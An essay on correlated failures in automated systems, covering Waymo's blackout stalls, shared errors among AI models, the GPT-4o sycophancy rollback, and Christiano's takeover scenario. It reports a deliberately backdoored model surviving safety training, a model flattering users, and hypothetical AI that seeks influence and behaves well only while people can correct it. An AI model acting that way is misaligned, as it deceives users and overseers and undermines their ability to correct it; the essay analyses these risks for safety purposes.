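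Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services in driverless cars. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the area without power. Some lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above usual and the assistants fell behind. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and worked faster to park the cars or return them to the depot. It resumed most of the service the next day.

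During those eleven hours, cars in the fleet stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes these as more than 1,500 robotaxis, but the filing counts stops, and there were only 829 vehicles. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

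The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so long waits were probably the exception, but they still did harm. The county's transportation authority reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation (SFCTA, 2026).

Waymo's phone line for emergency services could not keep up either. The city's emergency management director, quoted by The Voice of San Francisco, said that her staff called it 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. NATS had a similar problem in 2023, when so many airlines and airports rang its traffic managers for news that the calls got in the way of planning the recovery.

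### What is still unknown about the delays

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that outside experts first suspected the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection to the remote assistants. Waymo instead blames the backlog of requests. This matters because extra assistants can clear a backlog but cannot help a car that has lost its connection. Nearly all the cars eventually drove on, which fits Waymo's explanation, but they might also have done so once a lost connection returned.

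Outsiders cannot work out how many assistants would have been enough. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that in January Waymo withheld the number of stalled vehicles as a trade secret. Three weeks later, Waymo published the number of stops, but not the number of requests or the average wait. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, or one for every 43. But SFCTA lists this ratio among the details that Waymo's representatives would not disclose at a city hearing in March, so the figure may not show how many operators were on duty at one time.

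### What changed afterwards

Waymo has tried to reduce the number of requests and to notice a surge sooner. Its staff can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so they need to ask less often. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights also triggers an internal alert. The company told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers. It has also given its emergency-line staff more training and set up a system for prioritizing problems.

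In May 2026, while considering Waymo's request to expand in California, the CPUC's staff asked the company how it would protect passengers during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams, how it limits a disruption and how it communicates with passengers. The staff approved the expansion and the updated passenger safety plan on 14 August, according to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

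San Diego's public transport agency had objected, citing the blackout as evidence that stalled cars might block its buses and trams. The CPUC staff ruled that this was outside their review, which checked whether the plan met the commission's existing requirements. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars can drive safely on public roads. The approval is therefore weak evidence of whether Waymo's assistants could cope with another blackout.

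### A queue of 800 vehicles

Remote assistance can quickly go from having spare capacity to being overwhelmed. In an invented example, a company has 800 vehicles and 20 assistants, and each request takes one minute to answer. On an ordinary day, each vehicle needs help about once every two hours, so the assistants receive between six and seven requests a minute. About seven assistants are busy and 13 are free, so a manager might reasonably think the company has too many.

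Then the traffic lights fail, and each vehicle needs help once every ten minutes of driving. At first, the 800 vehicles make about 80 requests a minute, but the assistants can answer only 20. After five minutes, about 240 vehicles are standing still, and after ten minutes, about 380.

Because a waiting vehicle cannot make another request, the queue stops growing once only 200 vehicles are still driving. Together they make 20 requests a minute, and the assistants release 20 vehicles a minute. The other 600 vehicles are standing still, so each stop lasts 600 ÷ 20 = 30 minutes, including the one-minute answer. The vehicle then drives for ten minutes and stops again.

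| Invented fleet | Time stopped per request | Vehicles standing still | Vehicles driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 20 assistants | About 1 minute | About 7 | About 793 |
| Blackout, 20 assistants | 30 minutes | 600 | 200 |
| Blackout, 40 assistants | 10 minutes | 400 | 400 |
| Blackout, 80 assistants | About 1 minute | About 75 | About 725 |
| Blackout, 20 assistants, but vehicles ask only once per hour of driving | About 1 minute | About 13 | About 787 |
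| Blackout, 20 assistants, but only 200 vehicles on the road | Under 2 minutes | About 20 | About 180 |

The example leaves out some problems that would make matters worse, such as stopped vehicles blocking those behind them. It is also more extreme than what Waymo reported. If 600 of its cars had been stopped at any one time, for half an hour each, the fleet would have passed 1,593 stops in about 80 minutes.

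### Adding people or removing work

Doubling the number of assistants to 40 would still leave half the hypothetical fleet standing still. The company would need about 80 to keep nearly all of it moving, and on an ordinary day 73 of them would have nothing to do. Sharing staff between cities is cheaper. If a blackout affects only San Francisco, assistants who normally help cars in Phoenix can help there. But if a bad update causes problems in every city at once, assistants everywhere will be busy with their own cars. Calling in people from home is also slow, given that the queue nearly reaches its full length in half an hour.

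Existing staff can free more cars with the same number of answers if they handle requests in the right order. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre that studies technology and law, observed that some robotaxis in the blackout were blocking others, so assistants might have to free particular cars first. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), the president of the firefighters' union describes the same problem with cars that travel in a line and all stop behind the first. If an assistant answers the fifth car before the first, the fifth still can't move.

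Reducing the number of requests is much more effective. In the example, 20 assistants are enough if vehicles request help once an hour instead of every ten minutes. Waymo's blackout marking works this way by replacing many separate confirmations with one staff decision, but a mistake in that decision affects every car in the area. With fewer confirmations, a car may also sometimes drive on when a person would have told it to wait.

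The UK system could have avoided most of the extra work by setting aside the one bad plan. NATS and the supplier defended the shutdown on the grounds that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were affected, and that a missing plan could leave controllers without data on an approaching aircraft. The panel still thought the system should have been designed to set the plan aside. A compromise would be to set aside the first few bad plans, alert the staff, and shut down only if the number keeps rising.

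Stored data gives people time, which is most useful if they use it to find the fault or reduce traffic in an orderly way. The four-hour store let NATS avoid traffic limits for the first two and a half hours. Remote assistants have no equivalent for a car already waiting at a junction, but the company could give cars instructions in advance for common problems, such as where to park if nobody answers within two minutes.

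Limiting demand works best before a journey begins. A flight that has not taken off can wait at the gate, and a passenger who has not been picked up can look for another way home. But a robotaxi company that only stops accepting bookings still has all its cars on the road, and they will keep sending requests for help until they park.

Withdrawing most of the vehicles in the invented blackout would reduce service only slightly. With all 800 on the road, only 200 are moving at any time. If the company keeps just 200 on the road, about 180 are moving, and the 600 it withdrew are not blocking the streets.

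Withdrawing the vehicles creates much less work if they park nearby than if they return to a depot. If all 800 drive 20 minutes to a depot, they will make about 1,600 requests on the way, which would take 20 assistants 80 minutes to answer. If each can park within two minutes, there will be only about 160 requests, or eight minutes' work. The company also has to act quickly. Five minutes into the blackout, the assistants could free all the stopped vehicles in about 12 minutes if no new requests came in. After half an hour, they would need more than twice as long.

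Waymo tried withdrawing cars early when a storm reached the Bay Area on 18 November 2026. The company said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). It then paused the service at about 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another broke down elsewhere in San Francisco. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams. The smaller fleet probably left fewer cars stranded, but Waymo would have had to pause earlier to avoid stranding any.

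A substation fire comes with less notice than forecast bad weather, but on the day of the blackout, traffic lights had been failing for up to five hours before the assistants fell behind. If Waymo had started to withdraw cars when the first lights failed, it would have lost an afternoon's fares in part of the city while its cars still seemed to be working adequately.

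## What changes when the fleet consists of copies of one AI model?

A robotaxi company could avoid a shortage of remote assistants by having copies of an AI model answer the cars' requests. When a blackout began, the company could start another hundred copies within minutes. But every copy would have the same training, so they would probably make the same mistakes. If one copy mistook a flooded junction for a wet one, the others would probably do the same and send more cars into the water.

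### Why copies share learned errors

A language model's behaviour depends largely on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model's answers score well. Copies have identical weights, so a flaw that training left in one copy is in every copy.

Systems that are not exact copies can still have a lot in common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that two AI systems may share: training data, the model they descend from, the training procedure and vendor, the surrounding tools and instructions, the method of checking their work, and the standard they check it against. Buying from a second vendor changes only some of these. For example, developers typically train on much of the same public text and code. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, which found vulnerabilities in at least 62% of the programs and broadly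 the same coding errors from every model.

These errors are harder to correct than ordinary bugs. CrowdStrike's engineers could trace their crash to a program that supplied 20 values where 21 were needed. A learned error can rarely be traced to one place, because nobody wrote it and it may depend on many weights that also affect the model's other behaviour. Developers can train the model further, but this may leave the error in place or create new ones. Ghanem describes an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which a model trained to insert bugs under a certain condition still did so after safety training. The researchers had trained that behaviour deliberately, so accidental errors may be easier to remove.

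Copies of a model do not always give the same answer, since they usually choose their words partly at random. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of two agents that notice a full disk. One proposes deleting temporary files and the other clearing a cache, and both may be right. An A320's flight-control computer switches itself off when its two units disagree, but the same rule would cause constant false alarms with agents like these.

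The variation gives some protection against random slips. If a model gets a question wrong once in 20 attempts, a majority of three copies will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if the model has learned a wrong answer and gives it 19 times out of 20, the majority will be wrong more than 99% of the time. He and Yu describe such a case, in which three monitoring agents from one model family all mistake a brief network delay for a broken machine and trigger an unnecessary switch to the backup.

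Small changes in the input can also change a model's answer. In a study that Ghanem cites, trivial renaming within a program changed GPT-4's answer about whether the program was secure in about one case in six. A model can therefore pass a test and then fail on a case that looks the same to the tester.

### Different models, same wrong answers

A company that uses models from several developers can still face shared errors. The repeat of the N-version experiment with coding agents showed that different models can write the same bug, and larger studies have since measured how much models' errors overlap on exam questions.

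*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. It used the published answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. On the Helm leaderboard, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%.

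Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared company and architecture. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on more than 99% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the result. If two good models give the right answer where the key is wrong, they count as sharing an error, which might explain part of the rise with accuracy.

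Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a stricter measure, which they call CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they are independent, both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. They would pick the same wrong option on a third of that 4%, so the expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is about 0.42, compared with 0 for independent models. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

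Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same band from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend, but they could not establish what did. They tested only multiple-choice questions, whereas most people ask models for free text.

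This similarity is a problem when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84 across the judges. This was partly because the more similar models were also more accurate, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy.

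Whether shared judgements do harm depends on the task. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interviewed the quarter of applicants an AI model ranked highest. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with less than 1% with random rankings. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation, where each employer had one job to fill, applicants on average got jobs they liked better when every employer used the same model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a quick comparison with crop failure does not show that sharing one algorithm is bad.

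### More recent models and larger panels

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers in June 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model, fitted to how often pairs of models failed together, predicted that all 67 would fail on only about 2%. Measuring models in pairs can therefore understate how often a whole group fails at once.

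The share of problems that every model gets wrong also limits what a company can gain by combining models, because neither a vote nor a switch to another provider can produce a right answer that no model has. But there were only 17 such problems, and errors in the answer key or the automatic marking could account for some of them. Chen had already had to re-mark all the answers because an earlier program misread the longer ones.

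Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single judge and far below the 94% expected from independent votes. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to work out how many independent votes the panel was worth:

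effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similarly correlated judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

Human annotators did better on the same measure, with four to six effective votes. But Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If models as a group read a sentence differently from people, that counts as a shared error, whereas people as a group cannot disagree with their own majority. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that how much agreement seems excessive depends on what one expects of independent models and on which models and questions one compares.

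A test on Colombian law shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Somebody who knew which model to believe on each question would have done very well, but there was no way to tell that from the vote.

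Choosing a checker from a different model family may also help less than expected. If two checkers each accept a share *p* of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. They then both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but cutting each checker's error rate to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%.

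Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a similar pattern among 15 models with published weights. They used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A company choosing a checker should therefore measure how often it makes the same errors as the model it will check, and not assume that models from different developers make different errors.

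### Votes based on the same evidence

Even models with completely different weaknesses can make the same mistake if they rely on the same false information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that proposes deleting a copy of a database. Three other agents review the proposal, and two votes are enough to approve it. A monitoring service wrongly reports that nobody is using the database. If all three reviewers consult that service, they may all approve the deletion. If two of them instead check the network traffic and the database's own records, they can see that people are using it and outvote the third.

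He and Yu simulated such votes with one faulty source of evidence:

| Reviewers | Evidence | Unsafe approvals if two votes are enough | Unsafe approvals if all three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | Shared | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Three different models | Shared | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Three copies of one model | Separate | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Three different models | Separate | 6.7% | 0.1% |

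These figures follow from the rules of the simulation, which used programmed reviewers instead of real models. The comparison also left out faults in the model itself, so different models could not do better than copies. He and Yu have written 120 realistic tasks for testing real models but leave the testing to later work.

The mathematical argument does not depend on the simulation. If one false source reaches enough reviewers to decide the vote, adding reviewers cannot help while the number of votes needed stays the same. Requiring more votes helps only if some reviewers use other evidence.

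Some checks need no AI model. For example, a short program can refuse to delete any database that has active users. The program still needs a correct count of active users, but it does not share the models' learned errors. Ghanem recommends such programs, along with mathematical proofs, for the types of fault they cover.

### OpenAI withdraws an update

When a shared fault gets past these checks, the company has to take the model out of use or limit what it does. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an updated version of GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, after the update made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* put ChatGPT's active users at 500 million.

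OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

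The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, and nobody traced the problem to any one of them. One change rewarded the model during training when users gave its answers a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. As with the A320, the company could go back to the older version before it fully understood the problem.

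OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. But people often like flattery, so a larger trial with the same measure might only have made OpenAI more confident. OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. It has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a launch over poor behaviour even if the other results were good.

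The recovery was easier than CrowdStrike's because the model ran on computers that OpenAI could update centrally. A developer that lets people download its model cannot update their copies this way. An earlier version may have the same learned error, especially if both versions were built from the same base model.

### Other ways to fall back

A company can also keep the model running and suspend one of its capabilities. If an agent takes unwanted actions on other people's websites, for example, the company can cut off its access to the live internet and let it keep working with stored files.

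A restriction like this works even if nobody knows which part of the training caused the behaviour, much as an interlock on the Therac-25's turntable would have worked whatever the software defect. But the agent can no longer do work that needs the internet, so a company can suspend a capability more easily in its own tests than in a service that customers rely on. Tests without live internet access are also weaker evidence of how a model will behave with it.

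Switching to another provider is most useful when one provider has an outage or releases a bad update. Chen's results suggest that switching helps less with problems that are hard for every model. Customers also have to prepare in advance, because instructions and tools designed for one model may not work well with another. If a large provider fails, many of its customers may switch at once and overload the alternative.

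Handing the work to people avoids the models' errors but runs into the limits that NATS faced with its manual terminals. Suppose an insurer's agents process 10,000 claims a day, and its 50 remaining claims staff can each process 40. Without the agents, the staff can handle only 2,000 claims a day, so the backlog grows by 8,000 a day. Once the agents are back and handling new claims, the staff will need four days to clear the backlog from each day of the outage, and may need longer if they are out of practice. The insurer could reduce the harm by deciding in advance which claims are urgent.

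### Could society lose the ability to recover?

These fallbacks work only while people can notice a failure and have an alternative to switch to. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that society might eventually reach a point where it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". Each of the several premises in his argument is open to objection.

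Christiano expects people to lose much of their ability to direct the systems they rely on. Machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than the goals they care about, such as less crime. People can correct the measures for a while, but he thinks the systems will become too complex for human reasoning. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he added that AI systems may be expert, fast and very numerous, and that companies may automate the work of understanding them.

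Carl Shulman, who commented on the essay, doubted that such a decline would be gradual. He thought that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and reverse most of the damage, and that people who had already lost that ability would soon lose nearly all control. His objection makes a long decline less likely, but it does not rule out the loss of control.

The argument also assumes that people depend heavily on machines. Christiano could not see how unaided humans would withstand a widespread failure without a large and perhaps very expensive effort to reduce that dependence. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined a society that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers. People would have no alternative to these systems, which could stop anyone who tried to reverse the delegation.

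In case every copy of the model fails at once, people could keep older models, models from other developers, conventional software and manual controls for essential services. This is a good safeguard if someone pays to maintain the alternatives through years when nothing goes wrong. Other AI models are a weaker safeguard because they share many of the same errors.

Many systems must then fail together. Christiano imagines a war, natural disaster or cyberattack pushing a few systems into conditions unlike those they trained on. Their failures make the disturbance worse, which pushes more systems outside familiar conditions, and frightened people add to the breakdown. Shared weaknesses would make each step of this cascade more likely.

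The measurements of shared errors are only weak evidence that failures would cascade through a fleet. Models often fail on the same questions, but in these tests one model's wrong answer does not make another model more likely to fail. Companies could also stop a cascade by isolating the systems that fail first, if they know how the systems depend on each other.

Christiano fears that society will not act without a clear warning. If people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. The CrowdStrike outage is a partial counterexample, because it led Microsoft to change its rules for security software. However, people could repair the affected computers, so the outage gave them little practice for an irreversible failure.

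Wei Dai, another commenter, thought that AI could go wrong in many other ways and that one vivid story might distract readers from them. Christiano wrote in reply to Shulman that his median expectation was for people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Accidents and unwanted goals

A widespread accident could happen even if no AI system had goals of its own. Christiano adds the more contested premise that training might produce systems that act to gain influence. Such a system could score well in training because good performance leads people to give it more work and more power. Developers then couldn't use high scores to distinguish it from a system that does what they intended.

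Christiano wrote that he did not know how often influence-seeking systems would arise. One reason he gives for expecting them is that many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, while few goals would match the intended one. But he also notes that developers train models by gradual changes, so a model might learn roughly the right goal before it is capable enough for influence-seeking to improve its scores.

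Accidental faults and unwanted goals would cause failures at different times. An accidental fault appears whenever something triggers it, whether or not people can recover. A system with an unwanted goal would have reason to behave well only while people could still correct it. Copies of one model would presumably share the goal and might all change their behaviour in the same circumstances. A long record of good behaviour would therefore be much weaker evidence of safety than it is for an ordinary machine.

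In Christiano's scenario, capable systems would still be working against people during the recovery, whereas after an accident, people can repair or replace the systems without resistance.

It may be hard to tell at first which kind of failure has occurred. Christiano sees no clear distinction between a system whose measure of success has broken down and one that is not pursuing that measure at all. The GPT-4o case looks like a small example of a flawed measure, since rewarding answers that got a thumbs-up probably encouraged the model to be agreeable. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model was trying to gain influence. The company restored the older version within days.

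Rolling back to an earlier version would be less reliable against an unwanted goal, because that version might have the same goal. A related model might also be bad at detecting it. Ghanem therefore argues that people should keep the authority to halt automated work as a last resort, in case all of its internal checks fail. That authority is useful only if the shutdown control does not depend on the systems it has to stop, and if people can manage without those systems.

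## Should automated systems be required to keep manual controls?

Companies have their own reasons to keep manual controls, since a stopped fleet earns nothing. But they pay for the controls every year, while other people bear much of the harm when a fleet fails. When stopped Waymos delayed an ambulance in San Francisco for 40 minutes, the patient bore the risk. If this leads companies to spend too little on fallbacks, a law could make them spend more.

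The argument for such a law has five premises:

1. Some serious defects get through testing.
2. Every copy of the system shares them.
3. The harm can be large while the system is down or misbehaving.
4. A control that people operate can survive the same defect.
5. The control costs little compared with the harm it prevents.

### How well the premises hold

There is good evidence that serious defects escape testing and that copies of a system share them, as the UK's two flight-plan computers did in 2023. But a shared defect is a reason for a special rule only if it can affect many copies before the operator can withdraw them. If it affects one car a month, ordinary recalls may be enough.

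The harm from failures of automated systems varies widely. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, whereas police reported no injuries when about a hundred robotaxis stopped in Wuhan. A stoppage could do more harm during an emergency, when thousands of robotaxis might block roads that rescuers need. Fortune quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, on the San Francisco blackout: "What if this had been an earthquake?" His remedy was for Waymo to suspend its service earlier, which doesn't require the cars to have steering wheels.

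A manual control, such as a car's brake pedal or a reactor's shutdown button, may not survive a defect in the automated system, depending on where engineers connect it. A brake pedal that pushes fluid to the wheels can work with every computer in the car switched off, but one that only sends a signal to the driving computer cannot. A rule that only requires a "brake pedal" would allow either design, so a useful rule would have to specify which failures the control must survive.

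Keeping a wheel and two pedals in a car costs little, but keeping people available who can use manual controls costs much more. NATS would have needed about 200 more staff to replace most of one computer's work. Moving stopped cars takes less skill, so the case for keeping manual controls is stronger there. Suppose 100 robotaxis stop at once and the company has 20 drivers on the streets. If each car takes ten minutes to reach and park, the drivers can clear them all in 50 minutes. Ten tow trucks that need 40 minutes per car would take almost seven hours.

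That example assumes that the cars cannot recover by themselves. In the San Francisco blackout, nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove on, so quicker answers from the remote assistants would have saved more time than manual controls.

Even if all five premises are true, they do not show that a person is the best backup or that people will use the control only when they should.

### If the automation is safer than people

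The best independent evidence that automated driving can be safer than human driving comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

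The two sets of records were hard to compare because companies had to report even minor scrapes until 2025, while people do not report about half of all crashes. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then read the descriptions of the rest and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. Across all the companies, 22% of 736 crashes met that standard, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). For Waymo's driverless cars, this left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles.

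Those judgements could be wrong, but even if the researchers had missed as many reportable crashes as they counted, Waymo's rate would still have been 37% lower than the human rate. The results also varied by city, with Waymo's rate 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there were fewer crashes to count.

This is a serious objection to any rule that keeps such cars off the road. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars drives 50 million miles a year. At the rates in the study, human drivers would have about 203 crashes over that distance and the fleet would have 64. If the cost of manual controls cut the fleet's mileage by 5%, and people drove those miles instead, there would be about seven more crashes a year. To justify requiring them, the controls would have to prevent at least as much harm as those extra crashes cause.

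But Waymo's cars in those years were adapted from ordinary ones and still had steering wheels and pedals, so the study measured the benefit of automated driving in cars that kept their manual controls. It supports leaving the automation in charge during a trip, but provides little evidence on whether recovery crews should have a wheel to use after the car has stopped.

The results also apply only to the vehicles studied, so a regulator can't use Waymo's record to show that a Tesla or a Zoox is safe without a driver. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

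### Passengers who can reach the controls

If a driverless car has manual controls that a trained driver could use to move it out of a traffic lane, a child or a drunk passenger can reach them too. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, warns that passengers might press a brake pedal by accident or on purpose and interfere with the driving system. Braking hard in fast traffic is dangerous even if the passenger has a good reason to be frightened.

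Some passengers also could not drive the car. They may have no licence, or may have called a taxi because they had been drinking. Others could probably drive to the roadside in an emergency, but they would be taking over an unfamiliar car just as something went wrong.

These objections are strong against giving every passenger a working steering wheel, but much weaker against giving controls to trained people. In some lifts, the brake-release lever is in a panel outside the car, where rescuers can reach it but passengers can't. A robotaxi could similarly have a folding wheel behind a locked cover, or a socket for a hand-held controller that works only at walking pace. Rescue crews would need to carry the key or controller, and it would have to work even when the operator's server was down.

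Passengers mainly need a door they can open without power and a way to ask the car to stop. A stop request should normally make the car pull over, so that passengers on a ring road are not left in traffic.

### When people override a system that is right

Trained people can also make things worse, as the operators at Three Mile Island did in 1979. During a coolant leak, emergency cooling pumps started automatically about two minutes after the accident began. Within the next few minutes, the operators stopped one pump and sharply reduced the flow from another, partly because they had been trained to avoid overfilling the cooling system. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that it would have been a relatively minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

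People with the same training can make the same mistake, as copies of a program do. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The core was not damaged, because they discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor had been running at low power.

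Three Mile Island offers evidence both for and against keeping manual controls. The operators made the accident worse by using controls that a rule might require, but they also used such controls to stop the leak after more than two hours, by closing a second valve from the control room.

Whether an override helps overall depends heavily on how often people use it by mistake. Suppose an automated system handles a million situations and gets 100 wrong, each of which causes an accident unless someone intervenes. Its supervisors catch 90 of those errors, but they also override it in one of every 1,000 situations it was handling correctly, or about 1,000 times.

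| Invented system | Accidents from uncorrected errors | Accidents from mistaken overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Full manual control, where one mistaken override in 10 causes an accident | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Safe stop only, where one mistaken override in 1,000 causes an accident | 10 | 1 | 11 |

The supervisors spot errors equally well with either type of override. Full control is slightly worse than having no override, while a safe stop prevents almost nine in ten accidents. This comparison assumes that a safe stop is available and would have corrected the same 90 errors. An aircraft in flight cannot stop safely, so its pilots need fuller control and much more training.

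### A second machine instead of a person

A separate automatic system can react faster than a person and is not affected by boredom. In 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. Their automatic warning systems instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who did not know this, told the first crew to descend. That crew followed the controller, and the collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft. Everyone would probably have survived if both crews had followed the automatic instructions.

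This is a strong reason to prefer an automatic backup when the danger is easy to measure and there are only seconds to act. A lift's safety gear and an interlock on a radiation machine are other examples. Requiring manual controls in their place would make little sense.

Designers have to anticipate a danger before they can build an automatic backup for it, whereas people can sometimes deal with unexpected problems, for example by moving a dead robotaxi that is blocking an ambulance. An automatic backup may also contain the same mistake as the main program or rely on the same sensor. Designers can use both kinds of backup, with the automatic one handling the first seconds and people handling what follows. US nuclear policy requires manual controls for the most important safety functions, even if a plant has an automatic backup.

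### The dispute over the Cybercab

Vehicles without manual controls have made this a practical question. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, entered commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles that lack permanently attached controls such as a steering wheel, brake pedal and mirrors (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

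US manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), and NHTSA can investigate afterwards. The standards were written for vehicles with human drivers, so they require some manual controls, but not as a backup for automation. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) quotes the rule that "service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". However, NHTSA confirmed to Commercial Carrier Journal that the standards do not require an accelerator pedal (*DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*).

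Tesla maintains that the Cybercab already complies with federal safety standards. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) explains that this position helps Tesla because an exemption would limit production, and the company wants to build millions of the cars. NHTSA is examining whether Tesla decided that some standards do not apply to an automated vehicle.

NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, to be answered under oath. It also asked whether Tesla had certified the car with temporary controls, a practice that could conflict with rules against disabling required safety equipment. Tesla replied by the extended deadline of 30 October but marked the entire response confidential, so outsiders can't tell how Tesla believes a car without a pedal meets the foot-brake rule.

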